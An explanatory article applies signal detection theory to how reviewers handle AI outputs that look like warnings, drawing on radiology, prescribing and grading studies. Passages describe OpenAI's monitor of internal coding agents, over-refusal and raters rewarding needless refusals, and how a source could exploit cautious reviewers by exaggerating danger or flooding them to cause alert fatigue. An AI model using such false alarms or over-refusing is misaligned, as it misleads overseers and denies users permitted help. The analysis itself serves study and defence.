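# How cautious human reviewers can be exploited by AI outputs that look like warnings

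## What is a precautionary default, and what does it mean for an output to look like a warning?

When an AI system flags something as wrong or dangerous, a person usually has to decide whether to act on it. That person often can't be certain the warning is true, and often stands to lose more by ignoring a true warning than by acting on a false one. For example, suppose a radiologist is reading a brain scan with AI software, which marks a spot on an artery as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall that can burst and bleed. The radiologist thinks the spot is very probably a harmless loop of vessel, but orders a follow-up scan anyway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two of the nine radiologists in the experiment said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they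 doubted.

A *precautionary default* is a reviewer's habit of treating a warning as true when in doubt. A *warning* is any output to the effect that something is wrong or dangerous and that caution is needed. To *accept* a warning is to act as if it were true, and to *dismiss* it is to overrule or ignore it. A missed aneurysm can kill, while a needless MRI scan takes some time and causes some worry, so a doctor may well be right to order the scan when in doubt. The two radiologists instead cited their own position if the case ever went to court, and what protects the doctor does not always help the patient.

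The habit can also be exploited, because a reviewer who resolves every doubt in the warning's favour will treat a false warning like a true one whenever they cannot quickly tell the two apart. The *source* of the warnings, which may be a model, a monitoring system, a company or a person using AI, can then get a scan ordered or an account closed when nothing is wrong. How far real reviewers behave like this is an empirical question. Some accept warnings they doubt, while others stop looking at warnings after enough false ones.

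### Form and truth

An output looks like a warning if it describes a danger and includes a request for the reader to stop or check, whether or not the danger is real. Such an output is *alarm-shaped*, which is a descriptive label rather than an established technical term.

The experience of curl, a free software project whose program moves data across the internet, shows that a report's style can be a poor guide to whether it is true. During 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many worthless security reports, many of them "AI slop", that it stopped offering rewards for finding flaws. Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports that spring came in at about double the 2025 rate and almost all showed signs of AI in their wording, but that the share describing real vulnerabilities had climbed back to 15 or 16 percent, at or above its level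 before the AI flood. A maintainer who judged reports only by whether they sounded machine-written could not have noticed this improvement.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. The review labels this concern plausible but untested.

### The four outcomes and how to measure them

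Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, sorts a reviewer's decisions by whether something is wrong and whether the reviewer acts as if it is.

| | Reviewer accepts the warning | Reviewer dismisses the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Something is wrong** | Hit: the patient has an aneurysm and gets a follow-up scan | Miss: the patient has an aneurysm and gets no follow-up |
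| **Nothing is wrong** | False alarm: a healthy patient gets a needless scan | Correct dismissal: a healthy patient goes home |

A miss can also happen when no warning appears, and people use "false alarm" for both the false warning and the action someone takes on it. Warnings are also not always simply true or false. Many of the reports that reach curl describe a real bug that is not a security vulnerability, so whether such a report counts as a false alarm depends on what it warned of.

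Each of the four outcomes has a benefit or a cost. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates this with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling on a day when it rains is a miss, which most people would mind more. The *cost ratio* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For example, a clinic that would accept at most 30 needless scans to avoid one missed aneurysm has a cost ratio of 30. The higher the ratio, the weaker the evidence needed to justify acting.

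The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which there is a real problem. For cerebral aneurysms it is about 2 percent of people. The *positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that are true, and a low base rate drags it down even when the software is good. A program that catches 91.2 percent of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5 percent of healthy scans will still be right in only about one flag in ten, because healthy scans outnumber the others by 49 to 1. (Kim and colleagues print 11.3 percent for this example, but their own inputs give 10.1.)

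*Sensitivity*, written d', measures how well the reviewer tells true warnings from false ones. A specialist who knows what a harmless vessel loop looks like has a higher d' than a trainee who does not. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of real cases that a test catches, whereas d' also takes false alarms into account.) The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before accepting a warning. A reviewer with a more negative c accepts warnings on less evidence, and the precautionary default is a low criterion. For example, a radiologist who orders a scan at the slightest suspicion has a more negative c than an equally skilled colleague who waits until an aneurysm looks likely.

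An accuracy score alone cannot separate the two. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 warnings, half of them true, and each gets 80 right. The first accepts 48 of the true warnings and 18 of the false ones, while the second accepts 32 of the true warnings and only 2 of the false ones. They have the same accuracy and the same d', about 2.1, but the first has a criterion of −0.7 and the second has one of +0.7. A hospital or security team relying on the first reviewer would miss fewer real problems but respond to more false alarms.

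The share of real problems that a reviewer catches is no better as a single measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this share can fall either because the reviewer has become worse at telling real problems from harmless cases or because the reviewer has started to demand more evidence. These causes can only be distinguished by looking at false alarms, which increase in the first case and decrease in the second.

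This also applies when the reviewers are AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check another assistant's recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The recommendations came with accounts of how carefully the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models caught nearly every error, whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58 percent to 96 percent. Rejecting a recommendation in this experiment corresponds to accepting a warning, so the model became much more inclined to find fault when it was already catching nearly every error.

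### Who reviews a warning, and what accepting it means

A *monitor* is a system, usually an AI model, that watches another system or its users and raises flags. OpenAI runs one over the AI coding agents it uses internally. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this monitor reviews sessions after they end, including the agents' internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Accepting a flag means treating the agent's behaviour as real misconduct, so someone investigates and may restrict the agent. Because the review happens afterwards, even a correct flag comes too late to stop the session it concerns.

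When a warning is escalated to an authority, the reviewer is someone outside the company, such as a police officer or an analyst at a body that handles reports. Accepting the warning means opening an inquiry into a person. A false alarm mostly harms that person, who has no say in the decision and may not know about it. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how often such warnings are true. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline to compare the number of referrals with.

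Slightly more evidence is available for child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier for detecting it. The company built the tool with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, a central hub for reports of abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported results from the first outside firms to try it. At one, fal, human reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the tool's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a positive predictive value. At another, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The second figure measures how often the firm acted, and a firm can act on false warnings or fail to act on true ones.

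OpenAI also estimated that the new tool would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. This would be a gain in sensitivity, because a stricter criterion alone would also have reduced the flags but would have missed some of the abusive images that the existing tool finds.

A refusal on safety grounds is both a warning and an action, because the user goes without the answer before anyone reviews the decision. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons from users under 18. According to Rijo, this applies even when there is no sign of violent intent, so a rule of this kind will block some harmless questions. Refusing a harmless request as if it were dangerous is called *over-refusal*. The user is the first reviewer and accepts the refusal by giving up.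 The people or models that rate answers during training are more influential reviewers. They accept a refusal by scoring it as the right response, which makes similar refusals more likely in future.

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, review AI-written reports of flaws. At curl, accepting a report means confirming the vulnerability, fixing the code and publishing a notice so that users can update. Every report takes time to check, even those that maintainers dismiss.

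### Automation bias is a different thing

The precautionary default resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes a definition in which the machine's cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can lead a person to act on a false alert, which is a *commission error*, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared, which is an *omission error*. The precautionary default differs because it favours only warnings, so a reviewer who has it would not relax merely because the machine had found nothing.

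Both habits lead the radiologist to order the scan, so an experiment that shows reviewers only false warnings cannot distinguish between them. The aneurysm study has this limit because it did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Distinguishing the habits requires comparing how reviewers respond to false warnings with how they respond to *false reassurance* (a statement that all is well when it is not) or to a silence that they take as reassurance.

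Lyell and colleagues made such a comparison by asking 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one drug that would have been an error to prescribe. In some scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it. In others it missed the real error and raised a false alert about a safe drug. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and gave them a reference work to check against. The students wrongly withheld the safe drug in 7.4 percent of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3 percent with the false alert. They prescribed the wrong drug in 49.1 percent of scenarios without alerts and in 77.8 percent when alerts were on but missed the error.

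So the students followed the machine both ways, which is automation bias. The results also fit a precautionary default on top of that bias, but they don't establish it, because how much more the students followed warnings depends on the measure. The false alert added 56.9 percentage points of error and the missing alert 28.7, but the students already missed half of the genuine errors unaided, so that error rate had less room to grow. As a share of the room available, the two increases are close, at about 61 percent and 56 percent. The odds of error, however, rose more than twentyfold for withholding a safe drug and less than fourfold for missing an error. The tasks also differed, since a false alert points to one drug to look up, while a missing alert leaves the student to search the whole list.

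*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, by contrast, cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that held generally, false reassurance would be more dangerous than outputs that look like warnings.

Human-factors researchers use *compliance* to mean acting on an alarm and *reliance* to mean treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms because an observer can count both behaviours without guessing at trust, complacency or any other state of mind. A precautionary default would appear as compliance that stays high even where reliance is low.

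### Acceptance and exhaustion

A source can benefit from a reviewer's caution in two opposite ways. The first is *acceptance*, where the reviewer acts on a false warning and the source gains from the action. For example, someone might collect a reward for a false flaw report, or a model might get a good rating for an unnecessary refusal. The second is *exhaustion*, where reviewers who have seen many warnings of little value pay less attention to the next one. This decline, known as *alert fatigue*, benefits anyone who wants a true warning to go unread.

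Exhaustion from alerts is a familiar problem in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and some switched the alarms off. More accurate warnings do not entirely solve the problem, because each one still takes time to deal with. Stenberg expected curl's better reports to make its maintainers' overload worse.

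People can profit in either way without intending to. Makers of safety equipment usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces most false alarms in safety-related workplaces to this fail-safe approach. A person who forwards a chatbot's account of a security flaw may sincerely believe it. Makers of radiology software commonly attach disclaimers that leave legal responsibility with the user. A doctor who overrules a correct flag may be held responsible, while a needless scan has very little consequence for the maker.

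## When is it right to act on a doubtful warning?

A reviewer who cannot find out whether a warning is true can still work out which mistake would cost more on average. Let q be the probability that the warning is true, given everything the reviewer knows. Accepting the warning is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and that mistake costs C_FA, the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing it is a mistake with probability q, and that mistake costs C_M, the cost of a miss. Accepting is the cheaper choice whenever q × C_M is greater than (1 − q) × C_FA, which rearranges to

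q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The loss from acting on a false warning, or from ignoring a true one, is only the extra loss compared with the right decision in the same case. It should include losses to everyone the decision affects, which can be very different from the reviewer's own losses.

If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should act on a warning when the probability that it is true exceeds 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad, about 9 percent when a miss is 10 times as bad, and about 2 percent when it is 50 times as bad. Most of the drop happens at low values of k, so even a modest difference in harm justifies a good deal of caution.

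### From probabilities to evidence

Reviewers rarely start with a finished probability. They have a base rate, p, and some evidence about the case in front of them. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence: it is how many times likelier the evidence would be if something were wrong than if nothing were. By Bayes' rule, the odds that something is wrong are the base-rate odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the threshold above gives the signal detection form, in which the reviewer should accept the warning when

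likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × C_FA / C_M

A reviewer needs stronger evidence to act on a warning when the problem is rare, but can act on weaker evidence when missing the problem would do serious harm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a version of this rule that lists the benefits of right decisions separately from the losses from wrong ones, and credit it to work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook on signal detection theory has the full derivation.

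The formula also fixes the best criterion, c. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a normal distribution in both harmless and harmful cases, with the same spread in each. Then the best criterion is

c = ln(required likelihood ratio) / d'

This follows from the definitions in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), which includes an example where d' is 2, the logarithm is −1 and c is −0.5. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. When the spreads are unequal, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds, but this shortcut to c does not.

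The best criterion is negative only if the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm exceeds the odds against a problem. When one case in 200 is bad, the odds against are 199 to 1, so a reviewer who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should still demand evidence that points towards a problem. This reviewer should act on a 2 percent chance of a problem, but the chance starts at 0.5 percent, and raising it to 2 percent takes fairly strong evidence.

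### An example with 10,000 items

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 items, of which 50 are bad. It catches 90 percent of the bad ones and falsely flags 5 percent of the other 9,950. That makes 45 true flags and about 498 false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true, is 8.3 percent.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A flag with an 8.3 percent chance of being true is well above that. The table counts each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 50.

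| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every flag | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Accept every flag | 5 | 498 | 748 |
| Treat all 10,000 items as bad | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 |

Accepting every flag leads to much smaller losses than the other two options. The evidence formula gives the same result, because a bad item is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a good one (90 percent against 5 percent), and the required ratio is only 199/50, or about 4. But only about one in 1,900 unflagged items is bad, which is too few to justify acting on them, however cautious the reviewer feels.

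The monitor could do even better by requiring slightly stronger evidence before it flags an item. Its d' is about 2.9 and its criterion is about 0.18, but the best criterion according to the formula is 0.47. At that criterion, if the normal-curve assumption holds, the monitor would catch 84 percent of the bad items, flag under 3 percent of the good ones and reduce the total cost to about 670.

The calculation is different for the reviewer who receives the flags, because the monitor has already filtered the items and the odds against a problem in a flagged item are only 11 to 1. Dividing by 50 gives a required likelihood ratio of 0.22. The precautionary default is therefore right here, and the reviewer should accept a flag unless their own evidence is at least 4.5 times as likely for a harmless item as for a bad one. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, the best criterion is −0.75.

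At this cost ratio, a source can be wrong 98 times in 100 and still be worth acting on. This tolerance gives an exploiter room to add false warnings. The monitor in the example raises fewer false flags than the limit, since its 45 true flags would justify accepting up to 2,250 false ones if the reviewer could not tell them apart.

That last condition matters because flags can be worth accepting on average even when one kind of flag is not. If half the false flags shared a recognisable feature that true flags never had, the reviewer should dismiss every flag with that feature. The record of true warnings is a reason to accept a false one only if the two look alike.

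The extra cases are also what matter when someone moves a threshold. Swets and colleagues compare two rules for reading mammograms, one that calls for further tests at a 5 percent chance of cancer and one that does so at 2 percent. In their illustration, the 2 percent rule raises the share of cancers found from 80 to 95 percent, and the share of healthy women called back from 20 to 50 percent. Among 1,000 women of whom 50 have cancer, it finds about 7.5 more cancers and causes 285 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer found. Switching to it is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of the average number of false alarms per cancer among all the women called back.

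Few people can say how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio behind their choices, or are unable or reluctant to reveal it. But it can be estimated from the flags they accept. Someone who accepts flags when only one in twelve is true is treating a miss as at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If they would reject that figure when asked, their policy is too cautious by their own standards.

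### Smoke detectors and snakes

Biologists and psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain why bodies and minds seem to overreact. According to the *smoke detector principle*, a well-designed defence will produce many false alarms when responding does little harm and missing a real danger does great harm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this to anxiety, pain, vomiting, cough and other protective responses. For example, suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent.

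Nesse's rule divides the calories used in fleeing by the calories lost in an attack, and it gives the same answer as the formula above. Fleeing uses 100 calories whether or not the lion is there, so a miss loses 9,900 more calories than fleeing would. The cost ratio is therefore 99, and 1 / (1 + 99) is 1 percent.

Nesse's conclusion that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms is true of noises exactly at the threshold, but many noises will be louder and more telling, so the overall share is usually lower. In an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse takes a danger 1,000 times as harmful as the response and a d' (a measure of how well the animal can tell real danger from harmless cues) of 2. If danger causes half of all the cues, 50 percent of responses are false alarms. If it causes a tenth of them, the figure is 89 percent. Raising d' to 4 lowers that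 to 65 percent, so better evidence helps considerably, but most responses are still false alarms.

The paper calls the principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. As the harm from a miss grows without limit, the threshold for acting falls towards zero and the evidence stops mattering, as in the wager. A source can try to exploit this by making the danger sound worse instead of more likely. A reviewer persuaded that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, when it is only 50 times as bad, would act on a chance as low as one in 1,001 instead of one in 51.

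*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) extends the idea to judgement. It argues that where one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful over human evolution, natural selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes in total. The paper compares this to a fire alarm, which engineers deliberately make too sensitive. Its tests concerned courtship. Among 217 students, women rated men as more inclined to avoid commitment than men rated other men (4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale). The theory predicts this difference, on the reasoning that trusting a man who then left was the more harmful error for ancestral women. However, the comparison was between two sets of opinions, so it cannot by itself establish which was closer to the truth.

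Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, formalise the theory with the example of a snake in the grass. There are nine sticks for every snake, a person who steps away from a stick loses 1 unit, and one who stays near a snake loses up to 50. When that loss is 50, the best policy is to step away even if the evidence is over five times more likely to come from a stick than from a snake. With nine sticks per snake, the odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of a stick, which is the 2 percent threshold again. Haselton and Nettle leave out this base rate when they describe a stick as over five times more likely than a snake.

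The theory supports accepting a warning only when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. If snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the same calculation favours ignoring weak signs of them, so the theory does not justify a general habit of accepting warnings.

### A cautious policy does not need a mistaken belief

The main objection to error management theory is that it confuses what people do with what they believe. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning "as if" it were true. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that a person can act as if something were true while thinking it very unlikely. They imagine a film star who will approach any woman he thinks has at least a 1 percent chance of welcoming it. If he knows that 2 percent of women would, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98 percent of his approaches will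 be unwelcome even though his beliefs are accurate.

On this view, ordinary expected-utility reasoning, which recommends the action with the best average result, already accounts for much of what the theory explains. Biased beliefs would need a further explanation, since a person with accurate beliefs and a sensible threshold for acting can do at least as well. McKay and Efferson allow that such beliefs could still be useful if something, such as the energy that the necessary brain circuitry would use, stopped evolution from producing accurate ones. For example, if people cannot judge precisely when an approaching object will arrive, they do better to expect it slightly too early than slightly too late.

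Their objection leaves the threshold formula intact but limits what anyone can infer from a high acceptance rate. The radiologists who said they would follow up an AI finding they doubted need not have believed it. In McKay and Efferson's model, the same increase in caution can come from thinking the danger more likely, thinking a miss more harmful, or becoming surer that one error is worse than the other. Behaviour alone does not show which of these caused it. Telling reviewers that most flags are false will therefore help only those who did not already know it. A reviewer who knows that eleven flags in twelve are false, and accepts them because a miss would be so much worse than a false alarm, has no reason to change.

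### What the formula takes for granted

The argument so far assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, that the reviewer cannot check a warning before deciding, and that the source does not change its behaviour in response to the reviewer's policy. Each assumption supports a different conclusion.

An animal that flees from a false alarm misses a chance to eat, which matters more if it is already hungry. Standard signal detection theory treats every false alarm as equally harmful. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which the harm depends on the animal's energy reserves. The animal uses one unit of energy per time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if its energy reaches zero or if it forages while a predator is present, and it must store ten units to reproduce. Under the standard theory, more predators should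 make the animal readier to flee. In this model they made it less ready, because an animal that fled from every doubtful noise in a dangerous place would starve.

The reversal occurs only if fleeing uses up reserves and the danger lasts. If a bad spell is likely to end soon, hiding until it passes makes sense. When Trimmer and colleagues added a risk of death that the animal could not control, the animal was most wary at moderate levels of danger. More danger therefore does not always justify more readiness to act.

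Review teams may face something similar if false alarms use up staff time or goodwill they will need later. In the 10,000-item example, accepting every flag stops being worthwhile if the average false alarm does more than about four and a half times the harm the team assumed. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Nesse gives the example of bans on parking beside fire hydrants, where a fire engine has less than a one in 100,000 chance of needing a given hydrant on a given day. Nesse has not done the calculation, but suspects that towns might be safer if they charged for those spaces and gave the money to the fire department.

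A reviewer can often check a warning before deciding whether to act on it. If checking has no downside, the reviewer should always do it. If it has one, the single threshold for acting becomes two. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives these thresholds for doctors choosing between withholding treatment, testing and treating without a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between.

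Suppose a check always gives the right answer and is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, while missing a real problem is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer should then check any warning with between a 0.2 percent and a 90 percent chance of being true. Checking all 543 flags in the example would be about as bad as 54 false alarms, whereas accepting them all unchecked would produce 498. When such a check is available, the reviewer should use it instead of accepting every flag.

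If the check costs 95 percent as much as a false alarm, however, only flags with a 1.9 to 5 percent chance of being true are worth checking. Flags with an 8.3 percent chance are now above that range, so it is right again to accept them unchecked. This gives a source another way to benefit, because a false warning that is expensive to check may succeed when an equally doubtful one that is easy to check would not.

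A stick gains nothing by resembling a snake, so the chance that a snake-like shape is a snake does not depend on how people react to it. But the people and systems that produce warnings may well gain from producing them. Even an honest source may face different risks from the reviewer. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* treats an animal's decision to flee and its decision to call as one decision, determined by the caller's own risks and energy, so a listener of another species hears a warning calibrated to the caller's situation rather than its own.

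If the source can also see the reviewer's policy, the reviewer can no longer safely infer from past accuracy that the next warning will be worth accepting. A reviewer who accepts everything because 8.3 percent of flags have been true gives the source a reason to send more false ones, which lowers the figure. The reviewer may not notice the decline. Nesse describes how people often react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely. An undetected false warning could similarly make the problem seem more common and make the reviewer more likely to accept the next false one.

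*Detection Games under Fully Active Adversaries* treats this situation as a game between a defender and an attacker who can alter the data the defender sees. The attacker can change the data only up to a fixed limit, and the defender must keep false alarms below a set rate. For long runs of data, the defender's best rule is to consider every original the attacker could have started from and judge the case by the most ordinary-looking one. The defender is certain to raise the alarm only if even that version is too unusual. In effect, the defender ignores any sign of danger that an attacker could have faked, and so will also miss some real dangers whose signs are easy to fake.

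## Do reviewers accept false warnings from AI, and why?

Reviewers accept some false warnings from AI and reject many others. They are more likely to accept one when it closely resembles a true warning, when they have little experience, and probably when ignoring it could get them into trouble. The evidence that people generally favour an AI's warnings over its reassurances is much weaker. Most of the research comes from medicine, where experimenters can compare a reviewer's decision with an established diagnosis.

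### False flags on brain scans and mammograms

The aneurysm experiment is the clearest case of reviewers accepting false warnings. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark on a vessel loop or another harmless structure. The radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was at each site and said what follow-up they would recommend. The table shows their answers for the falsely marked sites, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

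| Readers (three in each group) | Rated "certainly not present", without AI | Rated "certainly not present", with AI | MRI recommended, without AI | MRI recommended, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a year or less of neuroradiology | 19 (63%) | 7 (23%) | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 (60%) | 14 (47%) | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) | 8 | 6 |

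Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. There were just three residents, and the experiment encouraged everyone to trust the software. Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five scans that the AI had marked correctly and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

In most cases where a rating rose, the same reader had been certain without AI that the artery was healthy. The flag had therefore created a doubt, whereas a precautionary default only determines how a reviewer handles an existing one. The residents seem to have partly believed the software, which is closer to automation bias than to precaution. They also read faster with AI, averaging 164 seconds per scan instead of 228, so the false marks did not lead them to spend longer checking overall.

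The same trust helped the residents when the AI was right. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. By a rough calculation, this benefit could justify the many false warnings they accepted. Among 1,000 patients, about 20 have an aneurysm, and software with the accuracy that Kim and colleagues assume for ordinary use would raise about 162 false flags. If the residents behaved as they did in the experiment, they would order about 65 needless MRI scans and find about six more aneurysms, or roughly 11 needless scans for each additional aneurysm found. That should be acceptable to a clinic willing to order 30 needless scans to avoid missing one aneurysm.

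Radiologists who review mammograms appear to be more sceptical. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one reader marks suspicious areas and a second makes the final decision. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI program whose maker, Hera-MI, is among the authors' affiliations. Four other radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could confirm, remove or add marks, and made 1,760 decisions about individual breasts.

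| | Cancer present | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader flagged the breast** | Second reader agreed in 303 of 316 cases | Second reader agreed in 201 of 394 cases |
| **First reader did not flag it** | Second reader found the cancer in 20 of 52 cases | Second reader raised a new false alarm in 55 of 998 cases |

The second readers overruled 193 of the 394 false alarms (49 percent) but only 4 percent of the true ones. Their criterion works out at about −0.9 for flagged breasts and +0.9 for unflagged ones, so they needed far less evidence to decide a breast had cancer if someone had already flagged it.

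Much of this apparent strong preference for warnings was justified, because cancer was present in 45 percent of the flagged breasts and only 5 percent of the others. If the second readers knew how common cancer was in this unusual group, the formula for the best criterion implies that they treated a miss as about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If they judged as they would in ordinary screening, where Sossavi and colleagues put the rate of cancer at 0.6 percent, the implied ratio is about 245. Under either assumption, the ratio is the same for flagged and unflagged breasts. The calculation is approximate because it pools four readers and assumes normal curves with equal spread, but it gives no sign that the second readers gave flags too much weight.

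How often reviewers overruled the AI's false flags depended on what it had marked. They rejected 63 percent of its flags on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits that usually look harmless), 46 percent on benign microcalcifications (which are finer and harder to judge), and only 21 percent on benign masses. A mass is the most common sign of cancer on a mammogram, and 72 percent of the cancers in the study appeared as one.

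The second readers were also more skeptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a radiologist, mainly because the second readers overruled more of the AI's false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the errors themselves, since a false flag on a coarse calcium deposit is easy to reject no matter who raised it. But the rate of corrections also rose from 13.6 to 19.1 percent when the researchers revealed who the first reader was. The second readers had good reason to be wary of the AI because they had received a one-page summary of its accuracy and common failures.

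Their scepticism also did some harm. They dismissed 13 true flags, all from the AI, and most of these marked small masses or subtle asymmetries. A tendency to accept whatever looks like a warning should have prevented these mistakes.

### Do people favour warnings over reassurance?

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did not settle whether people favour warnings or simply follow the machine whether it warns them or not. Two more recent papers used tasks in which false warnings and missed warnings are easier to compare.

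Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Some teachers got work with four right answers out of five, which deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. The rest got work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. Every teacher saw a list of which answers were right and then gave their own mark.

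When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, which is not a significant difference. These distances do not measure how many teachers corrected the suggested mark.

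The estimated effect of the AI label on lenient marks is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to +0.41 points that includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But the two effects differed significantly when compared directly, so the label probably does matter more when the mark is harsh. Whichever label they saw, the teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient than when it was harsh. They had no general preference for severity, and the AI label only made them somewhat less willing to raise a mark that was too low.

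A harsh mark is only partly comparable to a warning, which it resembles in implying that something is wrong with the work. Accepting a warning is usually the safe choice, but leaving a mark too low is unfair to the student, and nothing in the task made too high a mark a worse mistake. Teachers also had little doubt that could lead them to err on the side of caution, because any of them could work out the fair mark from the list of right answers. The experiment therefore shows that a harsh judgment can survive review better when it seems to come from an AI, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to danger.

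Reviewers may accept false warnings from AI because they take strictness as a sign of skill. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says of AI, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper's evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, although the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may partly have been justifying those choices.

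Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used a task more like reviewing a medical warning. Online volunteers classified patients as healthy or ill by judging whether images of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them correctly on most samples but always incorrectly on one kind, in which the cells were split 60 to 40. This error was a false alarm for some volunteers and a miss for others.

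In the first experiment, 175 volunteers followed the false alarms more often than the misses. The researchers had not expected this, so they tested it in two more experiments, with 198 and 243 people. Neither showed a significant difference between false alarms and misses.

Reviewers may still have a modest preference for warnings. In the second experiment, volunteers who had not been told that AI can be wrong made errors on 35 percent of the misleading samples when the AI raised false alarms and on 24 percent when it missed the disease. In the third, the effect of the direction of the AI's error (false alarm or miss) narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The experiments could detect a general habit of caution, but not caution about harming a patient or being held accountable, because the volunteers faced neither risk.

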